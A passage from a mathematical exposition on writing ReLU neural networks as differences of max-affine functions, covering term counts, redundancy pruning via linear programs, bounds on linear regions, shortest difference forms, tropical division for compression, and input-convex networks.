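Constants come from shorter paths that end at a bias. The output's own bias gives 7 to F. The bias 42 passes through the weight 2 and gives 84 to F, and the bias 33 passes through −5, which makes one switch, and gives 165 to G. The two terms are therefore

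19x₁ + 10x₂ + 91 and 16x₂ + 165.

Their difference is 19x₁ − 6x₂ − 74. At the input (10, 0), where all three units are on, the difference equals 116. Running the network on this input gives hidden outputs of 112 and 23, so its final output is 2·112 − 5·23 + 7, which is also 116.

When a unit is off in the game, the player stops and the path ends, contributing nothing more. In the difference form, however, F takes its term from G′ instead of H when the unit is off, so a path that reaches the F copy of the unit moves to the G copy and continues. The same product then appears in the term of F and in the matching term of G, and subtracting G from F cancels it.

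Every product in a slope contains exactly one weight part from each layer, so the degree of the slope is the number of layers of weights. This is 2 in the example and 4 in a network with three hidden layers and an output unit. No weight appears twice in the same product, so there are no squares or higher powers. A constant can reach the same degree but also has products of lower degree, because a first-layer bias is multiplied by one weight part from every later layer, while the output unit's bias is not multiplied by any weight.

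These polynomials are long. In a network with three hidden layers of 10 units, 10 · 10 · 10 = 1,000 paths lead from the output to each input. Each path crosses four weights with two parts each, giving 16 combinations, half of which end in an F copy. Each slope is therefore a sum of 8,000 products for each input. With numerical weights, one part of every weight is zero, so each path has at most one nonzero product, and at most 1,000 of the 8,000 products are nonzero.

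### What happens when a weight changes sign

The coefficients are polynomials in the parts w⁺ and w⁻, and these are not polynomials in w. One coefficient of the trench network is enough to see the consequences. The trench unit has a weight p on the tent unit, the tent unit has weights v₁ and v₂ on the two hidden units, and these have weights u₁ and u₂ on the input. Leave the first layer unsplit. The term of H with every unit on has slope

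A = p⁺(v₁⁺u₁ + v₂⁺u₂) + p⁻(v₁⁻u₁ + v₂⁻u₂).

With p = −2, v₁ = 1, v₂ = −2 and u₁ = u₂ = 1, only the product p⁻v₂⁻u₂ is nonzero, so A = 2 · 2 · 1 = 4, which is the slope of the term 4x − 3.

Now keep v₁, u₁ and u₂ at 1 and let p and v₂ vary:

| | v₂ ≥ 0 | v₂ ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| p ≥ 0 | A = p + pv₂ | A = p |
| p ≤ 0 | A = 0 | A = pv₂ |

In each of the four cases, A is a polynomial in p and v₂. The expressions agree where two cases meet, so A changes continuously when a weight passes through zero. But no single polynomial covers all four cases, because A is 0 whenever p is negative and v₂ is positive, but not everywhere, and any polynomial that is 0 throughout that region is 0 everywhere.

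In general, once the signs of all weights are fixed, every coefficient becomes a polynomial in the weights themselves, because w⁺ = w and w⁻ = 0 when w ≥ 0, while w⁺ = 0 and w⁻ = −w when w < 0. If the signs are free to change, each coefficient is a continuous, piecewise polynomial function of the weights, and the polynomial can change only where some weight is zero. N weights have 2ᴺ possible sign patterns, though many of them may give a particular coefficient the same polynomial. Biases cause no such changes because the recursion does not split them into positive and negative parts. Finite thresholds cause none either.

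The breaks belong to the way the formula divides the function between F and G. They are not in the slopes of the function's own pieces. In the trench network, the matching term of G has slope

p⁻(v₁⁺u₁ + v₂⁺u₂) + p⁺(v₁⁻u₁ + v₂⁻u₂).

Subtracting this from A leaves

(p⁺ − p⁻)((v₁⁺ − v₁⁻)u₁ + (v₂⁺ − v₂⁻)u₂) = p(v₁u₁ + v₂u₂),

and all the positive and negative parts have gone. With the original numbers this is −2 · (1 − 2) = 2, which is the slope of the trench between 1.5 and 2.

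In *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) fix a finite set of inputs and treat the network's outputs as functions of the weights and biases. As long as no unit switches on or off at any of these inputs, the outputs are polynomials whose degree equals the number of layers and in which no parameter is squared. Over the whole parameter space, the outputs are only piecewise polynomial, with breaks where a unit switches at one of the chosen inputs. A weight changing sign does not by itself cause a break in the outputs, so the same parameters can lie on a break of the coefficients but not of the outputs, or the other way round.

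### Why the labels depend only on the architecture

Each term records a series of choices, and these choices can serve as its label. The rules for making labels are as follows.

- In the first hidden layer, G has a single term, so there is nothing to choose. F has two terms, which get the labels "on" and "off".
- In every later layer, a label for H or for G consists of one label from Fⱼ and one label from Gⱼ for each unit j of the layer before.
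- A label for F is the word "on" followed by a label for H, or the word "off" followed by a label for G.

To apply these rules one has to know how many layers there are and how many units each of them has. No weight or bias comes into them. This is the whole reason why the index sets depend only on the architecture. (An affine output layer has no "on" or "off" of its own, so its F is simply H. Whether the last layer has a ReLU is therefore part of the architecture too.)

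The rules still apply when a weight is zero. Then 0·max(a, b) becomes max(0·a, 0·b), a list of two equal entries that both keep their labels.

Valluri and Campbell instead treat the coefficients as formal polynomials, with letters for the entries of W⁺ and W⁻. The formula can then be written once for each architecture and applied to any network of that architecture by substituting numbers. No two formal terms in the same list are equal, because the letters wⱼ⁺ and wⱼ⁻ identify which choice belongs to which unit, and the bias b distinguishes "on" from "off". Once numbers are substituted, some terms nearly always coincide, because one part of every weight is zero and the choices multiplied by that part no longer affect the result.

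The tent network with a ReLU at the output shows what can change and what cannot. Keep v₁ = 1 and vary v₂, the output weight of the unit that computes ReLU(x − 1):

| v₂ | Labels in F and G | Different terms in F | Needed in F | Different terms in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8 and 4 | 0, x, 2x − 2 | all three | 0, 2x − 2 |
| −0.5 | 8 and 4 | 0, x, 0.5x − 0.5 | 0, x | 0, 0.5x − 0.5 |
| 0 | 8 and 4 | 0, x | both | 0 |
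| 2 | 8 and 4 | 0, x, 2x − 2, 3x − 2 | 0, x, 3x − 2 | 0 |

In G every term is needed. In F, the term −v₂(x − 1) is redundant at v₂ = −0.5, because it always lies below the larger of 0 and x, but it becomes necessary when v₂ falls below −1. No sign changes at v₂ = −1. A term can therefore become redundant or necessary while the same polynomials still give all the coefficients.

Training changes a network's weights, and with them the coefficients, which terms coincide and which are redundant, but it doesn't change the labels. Lezeau and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output for 200 epochs and found that the number of terms changed. Their definition of a signomial requires all slopes to be different, so terms with equal slopes merge. In a network of this shape with an affine output, each maximum has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labels throughout training. If k of the ten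 output weights are positive and the others negative, merging normally leaves 2ᵏ terms in F and 2¹⁰⁻ᵏ in G. With five positive weights that makes 32 + 32 = 64 terms, and with six it makes 64 + 16 = 80. The merged count can therefore jump when an output weight changes sign, even though the unmerged lists stay the same length.

### How many terms there are

Counting labels is now a matter of multiplication. Suppose each unit in some layer has m terms in G and 2m terms in F, and the layer has d units. A label for G in the next layer takes one of 2m labels and one of m labels for each of the d units, so the new number of terms is

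m′ = (2m · m)ᵈ = (2m²)ᵈ.

H has equally many, so F again has twice as many as G. The first hidden layer starts this off with m = 1. In logarithms, the rule is

log₂ m′ = d(2 log₂ m + 1).

Let the hidden layers have d₁, …, d₍L−1₎ units, and let layer L be a single output unit with ReLU. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

log₂ m = d₍L−1₎ + 2·d₍L−2₎d₍L−1₎ + 4·d₍L−3₎d₍L−2₎d₍L−1₎ + … + 2^(L−2)·d₁d₂···d₍L−1₎.

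This is the bound that Brandenburg and colleagues prove in their paper on real tropical geometry, where they write it as

log₂ m ≤ Σₖ 2^(L−1−k) dₖ···d₍L−1₎, with k running from 1 to L − 1,

and 2m terms for F. For the unmerged lists it is an equality. For the trench network, with hidden layers of two units and one unit, log₂ m = 1 + 2 · 2 · 1 = 5, which agrees with the 32 and 64 terms counted earlier. If the output is affine, F loses its doubling and has m terms as well.

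The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, so a network that takes a million pixels has as many terms as one with the same hidden layers and a single input. The larger input only makes the slope vectors longer.

For three hidden layers of 10 units and one output unit, the count grows like this:

| Unit in | log₂ of terms in G | log₂ of terms in F |
|---|---|---|
| first hidden layer | 0 | 1 |
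| second hidden layer | 10 | 11 |
| third hidden layer | 210 | 211 |
| output layer | 4,210 | 4,211 |

So G has 2⁴²¹⁰ terms, a number with 1,268 digits. If all 30 hidden units were in a single layer, G would have only 2³⁰ terms, or about a billion.

Because the numbers of terms are fixed, every function that an architecture can compute has a difference form with the same 2m and m places, so Brandenburg and colleagues can describe all of these functions as a subset of one space of coefficients. They point out that for most individual functions the decomposition is far from the shortest possible. But a format that all the functions share cannot be arbitrarily short. If the architecture can compute a convex function f with k pieces, then F = f + G must fold wherever f does, because adding the convex function G cannot flatten an upward fold. F therefore needs at least k terms.

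### Why there are more terms than activation patterns

The network with three hidden layers of 10 has 31 ReLU units, including the output unit. An activation pattern consists of one yes-or-no choice per unit, so there are at most 2³¹ patterns, about two billion. A label for G consists of 4,210 such choices, although only 30 units lie behind the output, because it repeats the choice for the same unit many times.

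Each summand of the formula counts the answers for one layer. A label for G at the output contains one label from the F of each unit in the third hidden layer, which gives one answer, "on" or "off", per unit and 10 in all. It also contains a label from the G of each of these units, which makes 20 labels. Each of the 20 contains its own label from the F of each unit in the second layer, so each second-layer unit gets 20 answers and the layer gets 200. By the same reasoning, each first-layer unit gets 400 answers and the first layer gets 4,000. The total is 10 + 200 + 4,000 = 4,210.

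The rules for labels do not require these answers to agree. In one label, a first-layer unit may be on in 173 places and off in the other 227. No input can produce this combination, since a unit is either on or off for any given input.

Deleting these inconsistent labels leaves F and G unchanged at every input. At a given input, a unit's F equals H if the unit is on and G′ if it is off (when H and G′ are equal, either choice works). This choice is the same everywhere the unit occurs, so choosing "on" for the units that are on and "off" for the others always reaches the maximum. In the 10-10-10 network, deleting the inconsistent labels cuts G from 2⁴²¹⁰ terms to 2³⁰ and F from 2⁴²¹¹ to 2³¹. Whether a label is inconsistent does not depend on the weights, so the shorter lists also depend only on the architecture.

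## Which terms of the formula matter?

For a network with three hidden layers of 10 units, the formula has 2⁴²¹⁰ labelled terms in G, and 2³⁰ remain after deleting the inconsistent labels. For given weights, most of these are usually redundant too, meaning that deleting them does not change the function. If the network has two inputs, at most 175,616 terms of G are necessary, whatever the weights. A linear program can decide whether a term of a single maximum is redundant. Shortening F and G together is harder, and nobody knows a procedure that always finds the shortest difference form.

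### Testing one term

Let F(x) = max(ℓ₁(x), …, ℓₖ(x)), where the terms are k different affine functions of n inputs. The inputs at which ℓᵢ attains the maximum form the polyhedron

Uᵢ = {x : ℓᵢ(x) ≥ ℓⱼ(x) for every j}.

Lezeau and colleagues prove that ℓᵢ is redundant exactly when Uᵢ is not full-dimensional, that is, when it contains no ball of positive radius. To see why, first suppose Uᵢ contains no such ball. Then every ball has points outside Uᵢ, where some other term is the largest and F therefore equals the maximum of the other terms. Since both functions are continuous, they are equal everywhere. Now suppose Uᵢ does contain a ball. Because the terms are different, ℓᵢ equals each other term on at most a hyperplane, and finitely many hyperplanes cannot cover a ball. So at some point in the ball ℓᵢ is strictly larger than every other term, and deleting it would lower F there.

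The test works only if the terms are distinct, so equal terms should be merged first. In max(x, x), for example, each copy attains the maximum everywhere, but removing either one leaves the function unchanged.

A linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, carries out the test. It looks for the largest ε such that some x satisfies

ℓᵢ(x) − ℓⱼ(x) ≥ ε for every j ≠ i.

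If ε can be positive, the term is necessary. If the largest ε is zero or negative, the term is redundant. For max(0, x, 2x) the three programs are small enough to solve by hand:

| Term | Conditions | Largest ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x ≥ ε and −2x ≥ ε | no limit, as x goes to −∞ | necessary |
| x | x ≥ ε and −x ≥ ε | 0, at x = 0 | redundant |
| 2x | 2x ≥ ε and x ≥ ε | no limit, as x goes to +∞ | necessary |

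The polyhedron for the term x is the single point 0, so max(0, x, 2x) = max(0, 2x).

Once equal terms are merged, all the redundant ones can be removed at the same time. The k polyhedra together cover the input space, and those that contain no ball cannot fill any gap left by the others, so the full-dimensional ones already cover it. Finding the redundant terms takes one linear program per term, with n + 1 unknowns and k − 1 inequalities.

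Pruning the lists of terms in a unit's F and G does not change either function, so a program can prune after every layer and expand only the shortened lists in the next. This avoids having to run 2⁴²¹⁰ linear programs, which would be infeasible.

Lezeau and colleagues ran the test on small networks with two inputs. In networks with one hidden layer of two to eight units, the share of redundant terms, averaged over 30 random initialisations, was about the same before and after training. They also compared networks with one hidden layer of w + 2 units to networks with two hidden layers of w and 2 units. The deeper networks had substantially more terms left after pruning, even though the total number of hidden units was the same.

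### The shortest list is unique

Valluri and Campbell prove that every max-affine function has exactly one list of terms without redundancy. Suppose two such lists give the same function F, and let ℓ be a term of the first list. Since ℓ is necessary, F = ℓ on some ball. The finitely many polyhedra of the second list cover that ball, so one of them contains a smaller ball within it. On the smaller ball, F equals both ℓ and some term m of the second list. Two affine functions that agree on a ball agree everywhere, so ℓ = m. Every term of the first list is therefore in the second, and the same argument works in the other direction.

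The necessary terms also correspond one to one with the linear regions of F. F equals each necessary term on that term's polyhedron, which is convex and hence connected. Different polyhedra have different terms, so no two can merge into a larger region. A max-affine function therefore has equally many necessary terms, pieces and linear regions. The numbers of pieces and regions can differ for a difference of max-affine functions, such as the tent, which has three pieces and four regions.

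### Terms as points

To see geometrically which terms are necessary, we can represent each term a·x + b by the point (a, b), with the slope vector a as its horizontal position and the constant b as its height. The term's value at x is the dot product of (a, b) with (x, 1), so the largest term at x is the one whose point lies farthest in the direction (x, 1). This direction always points upwards because its last coordinate is 1.

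The farthest point in any direction is a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the points. Since only upward directions occur, the necessary terms are those whose points are corners on the upper side of the hull. In max(0, x, 2x), the points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The middle point (1, 0) is not a corner, so the term x is redundant. The tent's network produced max(0, x, x − 2, 2x − 2), whose points (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, −2) and (2, −2) form a parallelogram. Its corner (1, −2) is on the lower side, so the term x − 2 is redundant.

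This also gives a way to prove redundancy without solving anything. A term is redundant if and only if some weighted average of the other terms has the same slope and a constant at least as large. In max(0, x, 2x), for example, x is the average of 0 and 2x, and an average never exceeds the largest of the values averaged.

Zhang and colleagues translate the recursion into operations on these hulls, which are polytopes (bounded polyhedra). Multiplying a maximum by w ≥ 0 scales its polytope by w. Adding two maxima adds their polytopes. The sum of polytopes P and Q is the set of all points p + q with p in P and q in Q. Taking the maximum of two functions gives the convex hull of the union of their polytopes.

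In the first hidden layer, the polytope of a unit max(0, u·x + c) is the line segment from the origin to (u, c). In the next layer, H and G′ are sums of scaled segments, apart from a vertical shift by the bias. A sum of segments is called a zonotope, and the tent's parallelogram is the simplest example that is not just a segment. F′ is the convex hull of two zonotopes, and deeper layers add such hulls, so their polytopes are generally not zonotopes.

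### How many terms can be necessary

The sum of m hidden units with positive output weights has 2ᵐ labelled terms. Its gradient can change only on the m hyperplanes where a unit switches on or off. The necessary terms correspond to the sum's linear regions, so their number is at most the maximum number of parts into which m hyperplanes can cut n-dimensional space.

Let r(m, n) be the largest possible number of parts. When the last hyperplane arrives, the other m − 1 have already cut it into at most r(m − 1, n − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing part in two. Hence

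r(m, n) = r(m − 1, n) + r(m − 1, n − 1).

With C(m, i) for the number of ways to choose i things out of m, the solution is

r(m, n) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

because C(m, i) = C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1). For 10 units and two inputs this gives 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 necessary terms out of 1,024.

Zhang and colleagues get the same number from the zonotope. A zonotope made from 10 segments in three dimensions has up to 92 corners. Of these, 20 lie on the rim where the upper and lower sides meet, and symmetry divides the other 72 equally between the two sides. The upper side, including the rim, therefore has 36 + 20 = 56 corners.

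Unlike the labelled count, the necessary count depends on the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Necessary terms, at most, for 10 units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 56 |
| 3 | 176 |
| 5 | 638 |
| 10 or more | 1,024 |

With 10 or more inputs, it can happen that none of the terms is redundant.

Most of these terms appear only when the sum is expanded. *Minimal Representations of Tropical Rational Functions* (Tran and Wang, 2022) also counts the terms of a sum without expanding it, by adding up the terms of its m maxima and subtracting m − 1. For 10 units of two terms each, this gives 20 − 9 = 11, while the expanded sum has 56 terms if there are two inputs.

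### From one layer to several

The same count, applied layer by layer, bounds the number of linear regions of a deep network. Take two inputs and hidden layers of 10, 10 and 10 units. The first layer cuts the plane into at most 56 convex parts. On each part the first-layer outputs are affine functions of the input, and so are the weighted sums that enter the second layer. Inside one part, each second-layer unit therefore switches along at most one line, and the second layer cuts the part into at most 56 smaller ones. The third layer does the same to each of those. The total is at most

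56 · 56 · 56 = 175,616.

For n inputs and hidden layers of d₁, …, d₍L−1₎ units, the bound is the product over all hidden layers of

C(dₖ, 0) + C(dₖ, 1) + … + C(dₖ, n).

With an affine output layer, the network has at most this many linear regions, and fewer if neighbouring parts share an affine function. Zhang and colleagues prove this bound in the language of tropical geometry for layers with at least n units, and note that it does not improve on an earlier one by Raghu and colleagues. For a fixed number of inputs, the bound grows polynomially with the width and exponentially with the number of layers.

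The bound also limits the number of necessary terms in F and G. The recursion G′ = W⁻z + |W|G builds G from the outputs of hidden units, so G is affine on each of the parts. Every necessary term of G has its own linear region, which contains at least one part. G therefore has at most 175,616 necessary terms, and so does F if the output is affine. The weights determine which of the 2³⁰ consistent labels these terms have.

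The reduction disappears when the network has at least as many inputs as its widest layer has units, because each factor becomes 2 to the power dₖ. The bound for the 10-10-10 network is then 2³⁰, which is no better than the bound from deleting the inconsistent labels.

Sharper bounds exist for some architectures. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam tightened the upper and lower bounds in 2018 and found the exact maximum for one input under conditions on the widths, according to *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026). Their upper bound uses bottlenecks. In any part of the input space where only r units of a layer are on, the layer's outputs vary in at most r directions, so later layers divide that part as if the network had r inputs. This lowers the bound for narrow layers, but with two inputs and layers of width 10 the bound is still 175,616 regions.

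A construction published by Montúfar and colleagues in 2014 gives a 10-10-10 network at least 35,000 linear regions. Each of the first two layers uses five units per input coordinate to fold a square onto itself, so that 25 smaller squares all land on the same one. Together these layers make 625 squares, and the last layer cuts each of them into 56 parts. If F has s necessary terms and G has t, then F − G has at most s·t linear regions, because F and G are both affine wherever a region of one overlaps a region of the other. Every difference form of a function with 35,000 regions therefore needs at least 188 terms in one of its two maxima.

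Ordinary networks seem to have far fewer regions than such bounds allow. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates the number of regions for several network sizes, with five random seeds each. At depth 3, the average was about 28 regions for width 8 and about 140 for width 16. The paper's upper bounds, which come from a different formula, are 22,500 and 1.73 million. The averages are based on estimates, but the gap is too large for estimation error to explain.

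### Why pruning F and G separately is not enough

The test examines one maximum at a time, and a difference can contain waste that it does not detect. In max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), the recursion's roundabout form of the function x, both terms of both maxima are necessary. Lezeau and colleagues give an example with two variables:

max(0, x, y, x + y) − max(0, x) = max(0, y).

Each of the four terms in the first maximum is the largest on one quadrant, so none of them is redundant. But the first maximum equals max(0, x) + max(0, y), and the max(0, x) cancels.

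Looking for common summands is the obvious remedy, but it has two weaknesses. Splitting a max-affine function into summands is easy with one variable but NP-hard with two or more, as Tran and Wang note, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. And even a difference with nothing left to cancel may not be the shortest. Their example is

ψ(x, y) = max(0, min(x, y)),

which has at least two difference forms:

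ψ = max(0, x, y, x + y) − max(0, x, y),

ψ = max(x, y, x + y) − max(x, y).

F has four terms and G has three in the form with max(0, x, y), while F has three and G has two in the form with max(x, y). In both forms, F and G have no common summands other than affine functions.

The polytopes show why both forms are correct. Adding max(0, x, y) + max(x, y) to both expressions for ψ turns their equality into

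max(0, x) + max(0, y) + max(x, y) = max(0, x, y) + max(x, y, x + y).

All the constants are zero, so the polytopes lie in the plane of slopes. Both sides give the same hexagon, one as a sum of three segments and the other as a sum of two triangles. A polygon can therefore split into summands in more than one way, unlike a whole number, which has only one prime factorisation.

### What is known about the shortest difference

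Folds are easier to think about than terms. The function ψ folds upward along the positive x-axis and the positive y-axis, and downward along the diagonal between them. In any form F − G, the upward folds must appear in F and the downward fold in G. Any other fold must appear in both, with the same strength, so that it cancels.

Extra folds are sometimes unavoidable. The strength of a fold is the length of the change in slope across it. Going once around the origin, the slope changes must add up to zero, because the slope returns to its starting value. Each change is perpendicular to its fold, so turning them all by 90 degrees shows that the unit vectors along the folds, multiplied by the strengths, must also add up to zero. The upward folds of ψ give (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), so no convex function has only these two folds at the origin. Adding one fold in the direction (−1, −1) is enough,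 and produces F = max(x, y, x + y). Extending the two folds to whole axes also works, but it adds two folds and gives F four terms.

Tran and Wang prove that a single extra fold of this kind always gives a shortest form for functions of two variables whose folds are all rays from one point. Functions of one variable need no balancing. For these, F needs one more term than the function has upward folds, and G needs one more than it has downward folds. The shortest form is unique up to adding the same affine function to both F and G. The tent has two upward folds and one downward fold, so its form, with three terms in F and two in G, is the shortest possible.

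Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich show that a network with one hidden layer has a unique shortest difference, whatever the number of inputs. This is because each unit folds along a whole hyperplane. As for the tent, sorting the units by the sign of their output weights gives this difference, but units that fold along the same hyperplane have to be merged first. For example, max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) is not the shortest form of x, because both units fold at 0 and have not been merged. When no two units share a hyperplane, the recursion with an unsplit first layer and an affine output, followed by pruning, gives the shortest form.

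A more general version of their result covers every function for which F can fold exactly where the function folds upward and G exactly where it folds downward. The median of three numbers is a good example:

median = max(x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃) − max(x₁, x₂, x₃).

The median of three numbers is max(x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃) − max(x₁, x₂, x₃), because the largest sum of two of them is the largest number plus the median. This form has three terms in each maximum and is the unique shortest. The older method, which extends every upward fold to a whole hyperplane, gives F = max(x₁, x₂) + max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₂, x₃), which needs six terms when written as a single maximum.

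Beyond these cases, no known finite procedure is sure to find a shortest difference. Tran and Wang suggested one for more than two variables. It solves the balancing problem around each place where folds meet, which gives a polygon each time, and then glues the polygons together along matching edges. Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich found a function of three variables for which the gluing fails,

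max(0, the largest of min(xᵢ, xⱼ − xᵢ) over all i ≠ j),

because four of its polygons cannot be placed so that all the matching edges coincide.

Their own approach fixes in advance where F and G may fold. The fold strengths then satisfy finitely many linear equations and inequalities, so the possible difference forms make up a polyhedron. They prove that every shortest form under this restriction is a corner of the polyhedron, so a computer can find the shortest forms by checking all the corners, although there may be very many. But the fixed list of folds may leave out one that the shortest unrestricted form needs. For ψ, if the only folds allowed are the two axes and the diagonal between their positive halves, the shortest form has four terms in one maximum and three in the other. The form with three terms and two needs a fold in the direction (−1, −1), which isn't on that list.

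The smallest form is also not always unique when size is measured by volume instead of the number of terms. *Minimum volumes of tropical rational functions* (2024) assigns a volume to each pair F, G and finds a function of two variables with at least two different forms of minimum volume.

### Compression by removing terms that matter a little

The linear program for redundancy also measures the error from deleting a necessary term ℓᵢ. Its largest ε is the maximum over all x of ℓᵢ(x) minus the largest other term, which is exactly the largest error that the deletion would cause in F. If ε is unbounded, so is the error, but adding bounds on x to the program makes both finite. If terms are deleted one at a time and the program is run again after each deletion, the total error is at most the sum of the errors computed for each deletion.

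A small error in F may still be a large error in the network. For the term x in the tent's F = max(0, x, 2x − 2), the conditions are x ≥ ε and 2 − x ≥ ε, so the largest error from deleting x is 1, at x = 1. Deleting it leaves max(0, 2x − 2) − max(0, 2x − 2), which is 0 everywhere. In deep networks, F and G can be enormous compared with their difference, so a small relative error in F can be an even larger error relative to the network's output.

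An earlier line of work changed the polytopes instead of deleting individual terms. Suppose every point of the old polytope is within distance δ of the new one, and the other way round. The value of the maximum at x is the largest dot product of a point with (x, 1), so it changes by at most

δ·√(|x|² + 1).

In 2022, Misiakos and colleagues used this principle to compress networks. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, their method separates the segments of the two zonotopes by the sign of the output weight, clusters similar segments, and keeps one representative per cluster. Each representative becomes a hidden unit of the smaller network.

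Kordonis and Maragos (2025), in *Revisiting Tropical Polynomial Division*, use a form of division. Dividing a max-affine function p by another, d, means finding the largest max-affine function q such that

q(x) + d(x) ≤ p(x) for every x.

The remainder r is then the smallest max-affine function for which p = max(q + d, r). They prove that the quotient and remainder always exist and are unique, if −∞ is allowed when no such q exists. The quotient is the largest convex function that lies below p − d everywhere. For example, dividing max(0, x, y, x + y) by max(0, x) gives max(0, y), the cancellation that separate pruning misses.

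One of their examples divides

p = max(−2x − 1, 1, x + 1, 3x − 3) by d = max(x, 2x − 1).

The difference p − d is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1 and falls to 0 at x = 2, so it is not convex there. The largest convex function below it takes a straight line from (0, 1) to (2, 0). The quotient is therefore

q = max(−3x − 1, 1 − x, 1 − x/2, x − 2).

(The paper prints the first term as −3x + 1, which would exceed p − d at x = −1.) The sum q + d equals p everywhere except between 0 and 2, where the remainder x + 1 is needed to reach p. The largest error from leaving out the remainder is 0.5, at x = 1.

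Division saves no terms in this small example, but it can in larger ones, because the sum of a quotient with s terms and a divisor with t terms can represent a maximum of up to s·t terms. By definition, exact division with the remainder dropped never overestimates p, but the definition alone doesn't limit how far the result can fall below p. The difference of two such approximations can be too high or too low.

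The exact algorithm lists the corners of many polyhedra, which can take time exponential in the number of inputs, so Kordonis and Maragos expect it to be usable only for small examples. For realistic networks, they use an approximate method that alternates between dividing data points into groups and solving linear programs. The compressed networks have fewer parameters in total and fewer hidden units, all of which are maxout units.

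They tested the method on four image-classification datasets, MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared it with structured L1 pruning, which removes whole units with small weights, and did no retraining. They report that division is very competitive when very few parameters remain. The baseline is modest, since pruned networks usually recover much of their lost accuracy when retrained.

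## When is a single maximum enough?

A maximum of affine functions is convex, so a network that computes a non-convex function needs both F and G. A convex function needs only F, but the recursion can still produce a nonzero G. G is guaranteed to be zero if all weights after the first layer are non-negative.

### Non-negative weights after the first layer

Start the recursion with the first layer unsplit, so that F = max(Wx + b, 0) and G = 0. If the next layer's weights W are non-negative, then W⁺ = W and W⁻ = 0, and the recursion gives

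H = WF + b, G′ = 0, F′ = max(WF + b, 0).

The same happens in every later layer with non-negative weights, so the network equals F alone. F's coefficients are polynomials in the weights themselves, because w⁺ = w for every later weight. These polynomials are the same whatever the signs of the first-layer weights. Lezeau and colleagues note the special case in which the first-layer weights are also non-negative, which makes all the slopes non-negative.

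For example, the tent's F, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) = max(0, x, 2x − 2), comes from four formal terms. The redundant one, x − 2, stands for the second unit being on and the first off, which no input produces. If the first unit's input weight changes from 1 to −1, the sum becomes

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 2) = max(0, −x, x − 2, −2).

G is still zero, but now the redundant term is −2, which stands for both units being on.

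### Input-convex networks

These networks cannot compute some convex functions, including ones as simple as f(x) = x. With an affine last layer, the output is a constant plus non-negative multiples of ReLU outputs, so it never falls below that constant.

Direct connections from the input to the later layers solve this problem. Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced networks of this kind in 2017 as input-convex neural networks. Park and Kim (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions*, write them as

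zₖ₊₁ = ReLU(Wₖzₖ + Uₖx + bₖ), with output c·z + a·x + β,

where z₀ = 0 and the z in the output is the last hidden layer. The entries of Wₖ and c must be non-negative, but those of Uₖ and a may have either sign. A direct connection adds the affine function Uₖx to every term of H and leaves G′ at zero. The network is therefore still a single maximum, with coefficients that are polynomials in the weights and biases.

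The weights on the connections from the input must be free to take either sign. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that a ReLU network with only non-negative weights cannot compute max(x₁, x₂), or even approximate it to arbitrary accuracy on the unit square. Raising the inputs of such a network can turn units on but never off. Each slope is a sum of non-negative products of weights over the active paths, so it can never fall as the inputs rise. But the slope of max(x₁, x₂) in x₁ falls from 1 to 0 when the input moves from (1, 0) to (1, 2).

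With direct connections, input-convex networks can compute every max-affine function. Park and Kim's construction uses the identity

max(u, v) = ReLU(u − v) + v

to add one term at a time. Let the terms be ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ. The first hidden unit computes z₁ = ReLU(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂), so z₁ + ℓ₂ is the maximum of the first two terms. Each later unit compares the maximum so far with the next term:

zₖ₊₁ = ReLU(zₖ + ℓₖ₊₁ − ℓₖ₊₂).

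The output is zₘ₋₁ + ℓₘ. The differences of terms are affine functions of the input, so direct connections from the input can supply them, and the weight from each hidden unit to the next is 1. The network has m − 1 hidden layers of width 1. For d inputs, it has (d + 1)m parameters, not counting the weights fixed at 1.

For max(0, x, 2x − 2), the construction gives

z₁ = ReLU(−x), z₂ = ReLU(z₁ + 2 − x), output z₂ + 2x − 2.

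At x = −1, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 4, so the output is 4 − 4 = 0, which is correct. At x = 3, both hidden units are off and the output is 4, which is also correct.

This network has two hidden layers, although ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) computes the same function with one. *Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes* (2026) notes that one hidden layer of width N can represent a maximum with on the order of Nᵈ terms. But these are special maxima, since each unit of a single hidden layer has its kink along a whole hyperplane.

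In general, the depth of Park and Kim's chain is unavoidable. Bakaev and colleagues prove that an input-convex network needs exactly n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n separate inputs, however wide the layers are. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) proves that two hidden layers are enough if the weights may have any sign. *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (2024) derives exponential lower bounds on the size of input-convex networks, so the number of units can also be a problem.

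A maximum of tangent planes approximates a smooth convex function from below, although the function itself is not max-affine. Park and Kim show that, on a bounded domain with d inputs, m terms can reduce the error in the values to order m^(−2/d) and the error in the slopes to order m^(−1/d). The combined error in values and slopes cannot shrink faster than m^(−1/d) for all such functions. With 10 inputs, halving this bound takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many terms.

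### Convex functions from networks with negative weights

Non-negative weights are sufficient for convexity but not necessary. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a negative output weight but equals x, which is convex.

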